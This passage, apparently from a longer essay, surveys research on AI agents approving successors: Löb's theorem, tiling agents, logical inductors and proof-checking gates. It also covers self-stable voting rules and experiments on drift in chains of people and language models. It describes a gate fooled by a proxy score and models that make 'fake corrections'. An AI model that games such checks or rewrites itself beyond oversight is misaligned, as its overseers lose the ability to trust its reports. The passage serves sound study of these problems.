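Write Safe(a) for "action a is safe" and □φ for "T proves φ". T can express □φ because a proof is a finite string of symbols, and T contains enough arithmetic to describe such strings. A knows that B will take an action a only if □Safe(a). To conclude that whatever B does is safe, A needs T to prove, for every action a:

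□Safe(a) → Safe(a)

This statement means that if T proves an action safe, the action really is safe. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 when a theory can prove such a thing. With "T ⊢ φ" as shorthand for "T proves φ", his theorem is:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

In words, T can prove that a proof of φ would be correct only if T already proves φ.

So if T proves, for every action, the statement that A needs, it also proves that every action is safe, including letting the brother settle his own loan. But T proves that this action is unsafe, because that follows from the definition. T is therefore inconsistent and proves everything, so A can trust B's proofs in general only if A's own proofs are worthless.

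The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then φ." It also uses the fact that whenever T proves a sentence, T can also prove that it proves it. The proof assumes that T ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. If T proved L, it would also prove □L. Since L is the statement □L → φ, T would then prove φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □L → □φ.
2. Combining this with the assumption gives T ⊢ □L → φ.
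3. But □L → φ is exactly what L states, so T ⊢ L.
4. Since T proves L, T ⊢ □L.
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give T ⊢ φ.

If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ states that T is consistent, so the theorem implies that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses it to show that a sufficiently strong deductive system can't trust all its own proofs and stay consistent.

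If a successor B shows agent A a proof that some action is safe, A can check the proof and reach the same conclusion. But to give B general permission to act, A has to affirm every judgment that B might make, as Weaver (2013) explains in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. Weaver adds that a machine thinking of rewriting itself can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses.

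A therefore can't approve an exact copy of itself. Under this rule, no program that reasons flawlessly can endorse itself, whereas under looser rules a program could become a fixed point just by returning its own text.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle extends beyond arithmetic to the standard logics of knowledge and belief that economists, philosophers and computer scientists use to model rational agents. One such logic assumes that a rational person never believes a contradiction. If she can also believe this about herself, and can form sentences like L, she ends up believing a contradiction. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this.

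### A chain of weaker theories

A can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T(0) be ordinary arithmetic plus the definition of safety. T(1) adds axioms stating that any action proved safe in T(0) is safe, T(2) adds the same axioms about T(1), and so on. A version that reasons in T(2) can approve a successor that reasons in T(1), because the statement it needs is an axiom of T(2). Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, since these axioms concern proofs in T(1), not T(2).

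This approval extends to later handovers, because the successor will appoint somebody only after proving in T(1) that the appointment is safe, and the axioms of T(2) cover that proof too.

But each handover uses up a level. A seed with T(100) allows a hundred handovers, after which the last version reasons in T(0) and can't approve even its own copy. A designer who wants a million handovers can start with T(1,000,000), but must choose the number before the chain begins. A seed whose theory includes every T(k) can put off that choice until the first handover, but its successor must reason at some particular level, and the countdown starts from there. Numbering the levels with transfinite ordinals doesn't remove the limit either, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

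The lost axioms matter little for most calculations. The worse problem for an endorsement chain is that the theories get weaker as the chain goes on, while the judges are supposed to get better. The seed has the strongest theory, and the versions that have thought longest can approve the fewest successors.

### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the same design repeats like tiles on a floor. Weaver describes two of their constructions. In both, each agent in an infinite series can justify activating the next with a proof, and no agent's theory falls below a level the designer sets at the start.

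One construction uses a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. Every agent has the same theory and acts only on a proof that things will stay safe for κ more steps. The theory has a restricted axiom of trust: if κ is above zero and the theory proves some statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

When A considers B, it knows that B will act only on a proof of safety for κ steps. The axiom lets A conclude from this that B's actions will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The handover adds one step, which A can check directly, so A has its proof of safety for κ steps and can approve B. B can approve the next agent in the same way. The theory stays consistent because the axiom is true for every value of κ. It is trivially true when κ is zero, and if the theory's theorems are true for one value of κ, the axiom is true for the next.

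The drawback is that an agent can't fully trust another's proofs. It can accept each conclusion only in a slightly weaker form, and the designer has to express every requirement as something that must hold for κ steps. This suits a rule such as "no interested judge takes over" much better than it suits a purpose with no natural step count, such as understanding what makes a life go well.

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) starts with a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The paper shows that this program fails to prove itself safe, and that a small change lets the program trust itself.

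### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so an agent that deals in probabilities might escape it. In 2013, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász that it called a "loophole" in a theorem of Alfred Tarski's. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) Tarski had proved that a consistent formal language of this kind can't define truth for its own sentences. Christiano and his colleagues replaced truth with probability. They showed that a reasoner can consistently assign a probability P to every sentence in a language that also describes P itself, and satisfy this principle:

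If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

In other words, if the probability of φ lies strictly between two bounds, the reasoner is certain that it does.

The bounds matter because of sentences such as G, which states that P(G) is below 1/2. If P(G) were 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that it is below 1/2 and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 0.7, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. The only consistent value is exactly 1/2. The reasoner can then be certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, while giving even odds that it is slightly below 1/2. It can know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly.

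This gives up little, but the result proves only that such a P exists. No program can compute P, and the result doesn't show that the reasoner would approve a successor.

*Logical inductors*, the algorithms Gao wanted to use to guess a reflection's result before it finishes, are computable. Garrabrant and colleagues introduced them in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor treats its probability for a mathematical statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. It adjusts its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

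This gives the inductor a form of self-trust. Suppose a statement's price is 40 cents today, and the inductor can predict that it will be 60 cents tomorrow. A trader could profit by buying today and selling tomorrow, then do the same with other statements, so the inductor eventually learns to raise today's price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's current expectations come to match its predictions of its later expectations. They also prove, roughly, that conditional on its later self giving a statement a probability above p, the inductor already gives that statement a probability of at least about p. This is close to what Demski calls endorsement, with today's inductor as Alice and its later self as Bob, but the match is inexact because the inductor, too, needs slightly blurred access to its own beliefs.

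The guarantee holds in the long run, so on any given day the inductor may still be far from achieving it. It covers mathematical statements, and applies only to trust in the same algorithm after more thought. In the earlier chain, this resembles A's trust in the same person with a month and a library, although a person's opinions can go wrong in ways the theorem rules out. The guarantee gives B no reason to trust a group of critics, and it doesn't apply to the survey-maximising program, which isn't a later state of anybody.

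Demski's current research addresses this gap by studying when one of two logical inductors should trust the other. One inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other represents progress in AI, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

### Agents with no reason to change themselves

By Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A causal decision theorist doesn't trust its later self in this sense, because it would rewrite itself before facing Newcomb's problem.

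Their theorems concern *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent should respond to each situation in the way it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses money, so a causal decision theorist refuses, which its earlier self would have wanted to prevent. An updateless agent pays, so its earlier self has no reason to change how it will decide.

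An agent that chooses its whole plan in one calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its results depend only on how it behaves. This is because any plan that includes self-modification does as well as a plan that produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because the agent settles all its decisions in advance, which leaves no later decision-maker for it to trust.

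A more realistic agent chooses one response at a time, and may have good reason to distrust itself. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice, and can't remember the first press when it makes the second. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks the chance that its other press is green is below one in three, it expects to earn more by pressing red, and can end up with only $5. It would do better to modify itself to press green.

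The theorem for such agents therefore assumes that these traps don't arise. It also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent judges the value of its future best choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. The proof appears to respect the Vingean Principle, since the agent doesn't have to know which actions it will take. But Demski and colleagues concede that the assumption about value almost violates the principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

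Demski and colleagues would like to rebuild the theorem on logical inductors, but updateless agents rely on their earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. An endorsement chain has a similar problem. A version that always did what the seed would have committed to would be stable, but it would waste much of what the chain had learned. They want an agent that acts on new information unless it has a good reason not to, but they haven't yet found a way to define one for this setting.

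Later attempts are tentative. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) records a suggestion from Scott Garrabrant to let instances of an updateless agent communicate, which might get them out of traps like the one with the buttons. An undated draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to replace the demanding assumption about value with one that allows errors, provided they average out to zero as the agent learns.

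### Good successors without a proof

Any agent that insists on proof will turn down some good successors. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies an automatic *gate*, a program that always gives a verdict on whether to replace one program with another. It proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any gate, someone can write a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either verdict is wrong.

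If its proof system is sound, a gate that accepts only proven improvements will accept no bad candidates, but it will miss infinitely many good ones. This is because a program could list every improvement that the system proves, but no program can list every real improvement.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the missed improvements may be strange programs that no chain would have reason to adopt. Moser and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a human. But it applies to a simulated volunteer with a time limit, like the one in Christiano's 2012 definition, since she is a program that always finishes.

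Hibbard (2014) raises a more practical objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. A proof about the physical world has to assume how likely different worlds are, and those assumptions are partly arbitrary. He concludes that such proofs are no more reliable than ordinary statistical estimates. That is fair for a single decision, but in a long chain of versions, proof can keep mistakes in reasoning from accumulating. It would not remove errors in the assumptions, and every version that shared those assumptions would repeat the errors.

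### The criterion itself

The survey-maximising program could pass the strictest form of this test. Each version could correctly prove that its successor will raise the average survey score, and the program would still give friendship no weight. A perfect proof that every successor will keep to the seed's criterion removes the risk of losing a good criterion, but it also rules out correcting a bad one.

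Even a good criterion may need a measurable substitute before a gate can check it. Moser and colleagues illustrate the risk with a hypothetical program that can do ten tasks correctly but takes longer on each than the gate allows. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another.

| Updates | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Broken | Gate's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
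| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly verifies an improvement in its own score every time, while the program loses half its ability. Nobody has tried to deceive the gate, and none of the programs refers to itself. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss here. An endorsement chain could have the same problem if each version judged its successor by questions it could settle in an afternoon.

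A designer might therefore reserve proof for rules that seem certain to be right, such as the rule against interested judges, but even that rule can exclude people who should have a say. In 1700, it would have stopped slave owners from ruling on slavery, but it would also have excluded the people they had enslaved, because they stood to gain from abolition. A chain with a proof that the rule would always hold could never have let those people in.

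## Running the chain for many people

Before a group can run an endorsement chain, it has to settle who may take part and how they will decide. Ruth can change her mind and name a successor on her own, but a thousand people who disagree need a rule for combining their opinions into one choice, and they may disagree about the rule too. Coherent extrapolated volition acts where people's volitions agree, but someone has to decide how much agreement is enough. If the group votes on that, it needs a rule for counting the votes and a way to choose that rule.

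James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this regress in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book on the economics of constitutions, and avoided it by focusing on unanimous consent. Later economists asked more directly which rules a group would keep if it used each rule to decide whether to replace that rule.

### Voting on the voting rule

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study groups that vote on whether to make a change or leave things as they are. Each voting rule is a threshold, which is the number of votes a change needs. A threshold s is *self-stable* if the group would not use it to replace itself:

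for every other threshold t, fewer than s voters prefer t to s

A self-stable threshold is a fixed point of a chain in which the group keeps voting on its own voting rule.

Suppose five voters' favourite thresholds are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and each voter likes a threshold less the further it is from her favourite. For each threshold, the table gives a challenger that wins at least as many votes against it as any other challenger would.

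| Threshold in force | Challenger | Votes for the challenger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Replaced |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | Replaced |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Replaced |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Survives |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | Survives |

With five voters, a simple majority rule has a threshold of 3, and three voters prefer a threshold of 4, so they vote to replace it. A threshold of 4 is stable because no alternative gets four votes. A threshold of 5 is also stable, even though four voters prefer 4, because the fifth voter can block the change.

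When two thresholds are stable, the same people with the same opinions can end up at either one, depending on which proposal comes first. Suppose the group starts with a threshold of 2. If somebody proposes 3 first, everyone agrees, and the group later moves to 4 and stays there. If somebody proposes 5 first, the three people whose favourites are 4 or 5 vote for it, one more than the two required, and the group stays at 5.

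In Barberà and Jackson's model, preferences about thresholds come from uncertainty about future votes. Each voter knows only how likely she is to favour a change, and wants the threshold that gives her the best chance of being on the winning side. People want a threshold above or below simple majority only when they expect to differ from the others. Even in a very conservative group, if everyone has the same 1% chance of favouring change, they all want simple majority, because whenever the group splits unevenly, each of them is more likely to be in the larger part.

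Some groups have no stable threshold. For example, a group might have three voters who each have a 1/2 chance of favouring change, a fourth with a 3/8 chance and a fifth with a 3/16 chance. Their favourite thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the threshold is 2, the last two voters are enough to raise it to 3, and the first three are then enough to lower it back to 2. The group keeps switching between the two thresholds, like the panels of friends and strangers that kept naming each other.

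Barberà and Jackson prove that a stable threshold always exists if the group rules out thresholds below a majority. Ruling these out also prevents two halves of the group from repeatedly reversing each other's decisions.

The other remedy is to have one rule for ordinary decisions and a stricter one for changing that rule. A rule is fragile when a looser one can change it. In California, school bonds once needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement, and in 2000 voters lowered it to 55% with 53.4% in favour. Majority rule is stable in every group if changing it takes a unanimous vote, but not if a two-thirds vote is enough. For example, in a group of sixteen where eleven people nearly always want change and five nearly always oppose it, the eleven have enough votes to lower the threshold below a majority.

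Stability of this kind is a weak reason to favor a rule, and Barberà and Jackson don't claim that stable rules are better. If changing the rules takes a unanimous vote, one person who likes them can keep them in place. If the rules also covered who may vote, a single slave owner in 1700 could have kept the vote from the people he enslaved. Adding a second rule for changing the first also leaves open who may change the second. In Barberà and Jackson's model, the second, stricter rule governs all such changes, including changes to itself, but they mention that one could instead add a third rule for amending the second, and so on.

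### Rules that have to choose themselves

A harder test asks a rule to pick itself from a list of rivals, where a self-stable rule only has to avoid defeat. Koray (2000), in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems*, applies this test to *social choice functions*, which take everybody's ranking of the options and return one winner. People rank the functions by what each would choose. If one function would pick the Thai restaurant and another the Italian one, anybody who prefers Thai food prefers the first function. A function is *self-selective* in a given case if it picks itself when the group uses it to choose among the functions. (When several functions give the same result, it's enough that one way of breaking the ties lets the function pick itself.)

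The theorem covers functions that are both *unanimous* (they pick any option that everyone ranks first) and *neutral* (they ignore the options' names). Koray proves that such a function is self-selective in every case, against every finite set of rivals, if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning it always picks the favourite of one particular person.

A dictatorship passes because it gives the dictator her favourite outcome. She ranks functions by their outcomes, so she ranks no other function above the dictatorship.

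To see why other functions fail, suppose that a function F passes the test and picks option a from a long list. Take any shorter list that includes a. For each other option on the shorter list, some rival function picks that option from the long one, because the theorem allows every function as a rival. Choosing among F and these rivals is the same problem as choosing from the shorter list. F has to pick itself, so it also has to pick a from the shorter list. A function that always passes the test therefore never changes its choice when losing options are removed.

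Majority voting can't meet this requirement. Suppose three people rank three options as abc, bca and cab. Whichever option wins, two of the three people prefer one of the losers to it, and that loser would win if the other loser were removed.

F avoids such cycles because the winner among any three options also beats each of the other two in a pair. Its pairwise choices therefore form a consistent group ranking, in which the order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a group ranking of this kind that respects unanimous preferences must copy one person's ranking.

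Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example of a reasonable rule that hands power to a dictator. The Borda count gives an option points according to its place in each person's ranking, so with five options, first place earns 4 points and last place earns none. Suppose three friends are choosing among five restaurants. Two of them put the Thai restaurant first and the third puts it last, while all three put the Italian one second. The Italian restaurant wins by 9 points to 8. The friends then use the Borda count to decide between keeping the Borda count and letting the first friend choose. Two of them want Thai food, so they vote for the first friend. If the friends apply that choice to all later dinners, she will choose herself whenever they reconsider who should decide.

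The friends were thinking only about tonight. If they had to choose a rule for the next thirty years without knowing who would want what, they would probably be more careful about giving one person all the power. The theorem leaves out both this uncertainty, which Barberà and Jackson's model includes, and objections to dictatorship as such.

The theorem also requires a rule to select itself in every possible case. In a single case, self-selection can be as easy as self-endorsement was for programs. Koray and Slinko describe nineteen voters and four candidates for whom four common voting rules each pick a different winner. If the voters then choose among those four rules, each rule picks itself, because the choice among rules has the same structure as the choice among candidates.

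Several ways of relaxing the conditions don't help much:

- Dropping unanimity only adds anti-dictatorships, which always pick one person's least favourite option. Such a rule passes because that person likes it least of all the rules.
- Dropping neutrality leaves the main results standing, according to Koray and Slinko.
- Limiting the rivals to functions that always pick somebody's first choice still leaves only dictatorships.

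Koray and Slinko change the set of rivals in another way, by supposing that a constitution bans *inefficient* functions, which sometimes pick an option when everybody prefers another. This leaves fewer rivals for the argument about shorter lists, and some functions that aren't dictatorships pass. The Borda count still fails, because letting the first friend choose is efficient and so remains a rival. The ban also has to come from outside the contest.

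*Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (2024) uses a weaker test, in which a function may pick any member of its own family instead of itself. The only families that pass are the family of all neutral functions and families of dictatorships and anti-dictatorships. Many families of rules that award points by rank, as the Borda count does, pass a still weaker version. For an endorsement chain, this suggests asking a group to agree on a kind of rule without specifying the exact version.

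### Whether the regress matters in practice

In *Social Mechanism Design*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) think economists have worried too much about the regress. People's preferences about rules, and about rules for choosing rules, are limited in complexity and usually follow from some general principle. Hardly anyone would insist on one kind of voting for ordinary decisions, a second kind for choosing the first, and a third for choosing the second. Someone who believes in majority rule will probably want a majority to choose the rule as well, so asking her about the tenth level would reveal nothing new.

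Abramowitz and Mattei assert this without proving it. It seems right about most individuals but is less convincing about groups. A committed democrat and someone who thinks experts should decide can each be consistent at every level, but they will disagree with each other at all of them, so the regress stops for each person without giving them a shared rule.

Abramowitz and Mattei have a way to settle some of these disagreements. The group starts with a simple majority threshold and considers raising it by one vote at a time, using the current threshold to decide each proposal. It stops when a proposal fails. The five voters from the earlier example would start at 3, move to 4 with three votes, and stay there, since only one wants 5. Raising the threshold one step at a time also prevents the early jump from 2 to 5 that trapped the group before.

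In this model, a person *accepts* a decision if it went the way she voted, or if her favourite threshold would have given the same result. The two voters who wanted to stay at 3 accept the move to 4, because three votes would have been enough under the threshold they prefer. The voter who wanted 5 accepts her defeat, because one vote out of five would also have failed under the unanimity rule she prefers. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that everybody accepts every step if each voter has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction.

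This result is encouraging for thresholds, which lie on a line. But successors in an endorsement chain, such as a panel of friends, a longer deliberation and a computer program, have no natural order, so there may be no small step that everybody can accept. The procedure also only raises the threshold. A group that starts at 5 stays there, and a group that reaches 4 can't go back if its members later come to prefer 3.

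### Asking people which values are wiser

These models take people's preferences as given. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial that collected real ones from 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion. In another, a parent asks how to handle a son who refuses to do his homework. The third is about what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

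A chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the AI should consider in its answer. If she began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices she had made and what she had attended to when making them. It summarised her answers on a *values card*, a short list of things to attend to when choosing. About 97% of participants got a card.

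Next, participants read three stories written by GPT-4. In each, a person moves from acting on one value to acting on another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When most of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. Participants thought, for example, that helping someone put her own understanding into words was wiser than giving her a list of different viewpoints. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle.

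To find the wisest values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from values that score highly themselves. One value, from a woman who had considered having an abortion, rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. This is only one example, but it is a promising sign that a group can find relevant experience without choosing experts in advance.

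Participants liked the process, which took a median of fifteen minutes. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if others hadn't voted their value the wisest. These figures measure satisfaction with the procedure, not whether the values at the top are wise or whether people would still approve after living by them.

The stories are the weakest part of the design. GPT-4 suggested which values might improve on which, and it was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. A good writer could probably make many of the reverse changes look wise too, so showing other participants the same stories in reverse would be a useful check. The lack of cycles may also be partly due to the consistency of the model that proposed the changes.

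An arrow in the moral graph resembles one step of an endorsement chain, but a bystander approves it, and she judges a change in values rather than a new judge. PageRank also relies on approval carrying over from one arrow to the next. Klingefjord and colleagues found that this seemed to hold for at least one step and called for more research, but an endorsement chain may need it to hold for thousands of steps.

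*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) divided the work between the public and experts. About 600 Americans helped choose goals for how a language model should respond to questions about mental health, and seven mental health experts helped refine the goals and wrote rules for achieving them. Public support for the goals was between 96% and 98%, compared with 76% for a full policy on the same subject in an earlier project. When a language model scored 65 responses against the rules, its scores correlated strongly with the experts' judgments (0.84). People seem to agree more readily on goals than on methods, which is a reason to let a group delegate the methods. But the researchers chose the experts here, and an endorsement chain needs a way to decide who should choose them.

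The arrows in the moral graph are an attempt to record when ordinary people see a new value as an improvement on an old one. The 2025 paper on full-stack alignment continued the argument for recording these judgments.

### Asking people about reflection

The survey researchers who warned against locking in current values put the matter to the public more directly. They asked 1,000 Americans how somebody should choose the instructions for a very wise and powerful AI, which might be a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot employee. Participants rated five possibilities, both as what should happen and as what they would trust:

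- The company that made the AI decides.
- The AI asks a wide range of people what they prefer.
- The users' own values decide.
- The AI does what it believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think.
- The AI considers many possible outcomes and takes the action it believes is best for society.

The last option did best across the three kinds of AI, and letting the company decide did very badly, especially on trust. Following the users' own values was popular for an assistant but much less so for a government adviser. Options that involved reflection generally did better than the others. Earlier surveys in the same series found that people who disagree on moral questions are often willing to let a process such as democracy settle those questions.

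In the first four trial runs, participants misunderstood what kind of AI the questions described, so the researchers rewrote the text until a fifth group understood it.

Still, the winning option has an unfair advantage because it promises the best outcome for society, which few people would object to. It also leaves the judging to the AI, without asking anyone to endorse a successor. The fourth option is closer to an endorsement chain because it relies on what people would conclude after long thought, but it describes a single deliberation in which the judge never changes.

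The survey also didn't show participants any conclusion they would hate. A religious participant might defer to long reflection because she expects it to confirm her faith, and an atheist might defer because he expects the opposite. The researchers count this as an advantage, since people with opposed views could agree on a procedure before they know its result. But they might no longer accept the procedure once they see the result. A follow-up survey could test this by giving participants an unwelcome verdict and asking again.

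## Testing chains of people and language models

Nobody appears to have run an endorsement chain from start to finish. A full test would start from several seeds, let each version choose its successor from a wide range of procedures, continue for many rounds, and compare what the chains concluded about values. The closest experiments each cover part of this test. Researchers have passed information along lines of people and of language models, asked models to revise their own answers, trained models on text that other models wrote, and estimated how well weak models could supervise strong ones. In all of these experiments the researchers chose each successor, so the results provide some evidence about how errors pass along a chain but almost none about whether a version would choose its successor well.

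### People learning from one another

Psychologists put 288 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette into 32 chains of nine. A student sat alone at a computer that showed a horizontal bar, and adjusted a vertical bar to the height she thought went with it. In each of 50 training trials, the computer then showed her the correct height. She then made 50 guesses without feedback, and the next student trained on those guesses as though they were correct. The students didn't know they were teaching anyone.

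The psychologists varied what the first student learned. In eight chains the height rose in step with the width, in eight it fell as the width grew, in eight it followed a U-shape, and in eight the heights were random. Within a few students, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on the rising rule, including all eight that started with it and 20 of the 24 that didn't. Three chains settled on the falling rule, and one still hadn't settled after nine students.

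Earlier research had found that people expect the rising rule and learn it with the least training. The students' chains mostly ended at this expected rule, as Griffiths and Kalish's theorem about chains of learners predicts.

The eight chains that began with the falling rule are the most worrying. The rule is simple, and at least one student in each chain reproduced it clearly, yet only two chains settled on it. A chain of careful judges might lose an unusual moral concern, such as concern for insects, in the same way, without anyone arguing against it.

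But the students had much less to go on than a version in an endorsement chain would. They saw 50 guesses by a stranger, couldn't ask questions, and (after the first student) never saw the original lesson. A useful repeat of the experiment would give every student the original lesson along with her predecessor's guesses, to test the remedy of a fixed record written by the seed.

### Language models playing telephone

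In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers to the next what she thinks she heard. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had language models play it in writing. Each chain began with a text written by a person. A model received the text and an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. Six models, three instructions, 20 starting texts and five runs of each combination made 1,800 chains.

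Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. To find out where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score after 50 steps from its score at the start:

final score = I + s × starting score

If s is between −1 and 1, repeatedly running the 50 steps brings every text towards the same score, I/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this score an *attractor* and measure its strength by 1 − s. Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity, on a scale from −1 to 1. The attractor is then 0.5, and a gloomy text that starts at −1 reaches −0.1 after 50 steps and 0.26 after 100. The equation has the same form as the earlier one for an error that carries over, with s in place of c, the fraction that each version passed on.

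Every combination of model, instruction and score had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity quickly fell close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them. Looser instructions made the attraction stronger, so it was weakest when models had to preserve the meaning and strongest when they only had to continue the text.

"Which procedure should replace you?" is a very loose instruction. If the finding carries over, a version that answers this question freely will pull the chain towards its own habits more strongly than a version with a narrow task, such as correcting factual mistakes in its predecessor's notes. A designer could therefore give the early versions narrow tasks, but they would then have less room to correct a bad seed.

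The first step was also a poor guide to the result of a long chain. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

The fall in toxicity shows that an attractor can be desirable. Developers seem to have helped create this one, since extra training to follow instructions appeared to strengthen the attraction towards low toxicity in the two models where Perez and colleagues made the comparison.

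However, the four scores are superficial and can't show whether a text still makes the same point. A chain could turn a furious protest against slavery into a polite description of it, and the toxicity score would improve. Perez and colleagues got similar results with 100 starting texts and with reworded instructions, so the drift seems real.

### Models revising their own answers

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested what happens when a language model repeatedly revises an answer using only its previous version. Three small models worked on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective questions in 144 sequences of ten rounds each. In every round, the model received its last answer with an instruction to improve or correct it without adding new information. In half of the sequences, it also received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or the verification of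 a fact.

DeVilling measured how much of the text changed from one round to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a check, the average change fell from 0.193 in early rounds to 0.087 in later ones, a drop of 55%. The drop ranged from 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 84% for Claude 3 Haiku. Accuracy on the arithmetic and code questions stayed level or fell slightly, so the growing stability of the answers was not a sign that they were improving.

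After the outside check, the amount of change rose by 28%. This is weaker evidence for outside checks than it sounds, because the figure measures rewriting, and a model can rewrite an answer without improving it. The instruction not to add information also made it likely that the unchecked answers would stop changing. Even so, only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences met DeVilling's main threshold for levelling off. DeVilling concludes that there is a structural limit on how far models of this type can correct themselves, but one preprint about three small models is weak support for such a general conclusion.

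In *FoE* ("forest of errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied five models that reason at length before answering and often work through a problem a second or third time. They compared the first solution with the later ones on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. Excluding questions where both were right, the later solutions turned a wrong answer into a right one in 0.9% to 7.1% of cases, and a right answer into a wrong one in 13.0% to 21.2%. In the remaining cases, both were wrong.

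These percentages make reconsidering look more harmful than it is, because they exclude every question where the model was right and stayed right. If a model was right and stayed right on 70% of the questions, a rate of 13% would mean that it spoiled its answer on only about 4% of all questions. The low rate of rescue is more informative. The highest was Qwen3-32B's on the mathematics questions, where later solutions rescued about 8% of the wrong first answers. The model may have been unable to solve some of the others by any approach.

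Jiang and colleagues also traced how one mistake leads to another, using language models to mark every mistake in a piece of reasoning and link it to the earlier mistake that had probably caused it. Correcting a later mistake helped little, because the earlier mistake kept producing more. Correcting the original mistake slowed the growth in mistakes considerably, even after it had produced others.

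A model may not correct an error even if somebody points it out. Jiang and colleagues inserted messages pointing out mistakes that one model, Qwen3-8B, had made early in its reasoning. When the model was still working on its first solution, it truly corrected the mistake 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, fewer than 5% of its responses were real corrections, while 64.2% were fake corrections, which changed the wording but still relied on the mistake, and 31.1% were refusals.

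This is a good reason to check each version of an endorsement chain early, before later reasoning depends on its mistakes. Suppose B, the person with a month and a library, starts to believe that survey scores measure everything worth having. A critic who objects that afternoon may persuade her. If the objection comes at the end of the month, she might accept it, add a paragraph about the limits of surveys, and still hand over to the program. The model in this experiment had all its earlier work in front of it when it tried to correct itself, so a judge who hadn't seen B's reasoning might do better than B at starting again.

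The evidence for outside checks comes mostly from tasks with known answers, like the million-step task mentioned earlier, and nobody has a program that can check whether a judge has understood friendship. People could still check facts along the way, such as whether survey scores predict what people later say they regret, and that might expose some bad judgments about values.

### Traits that inspection can miss

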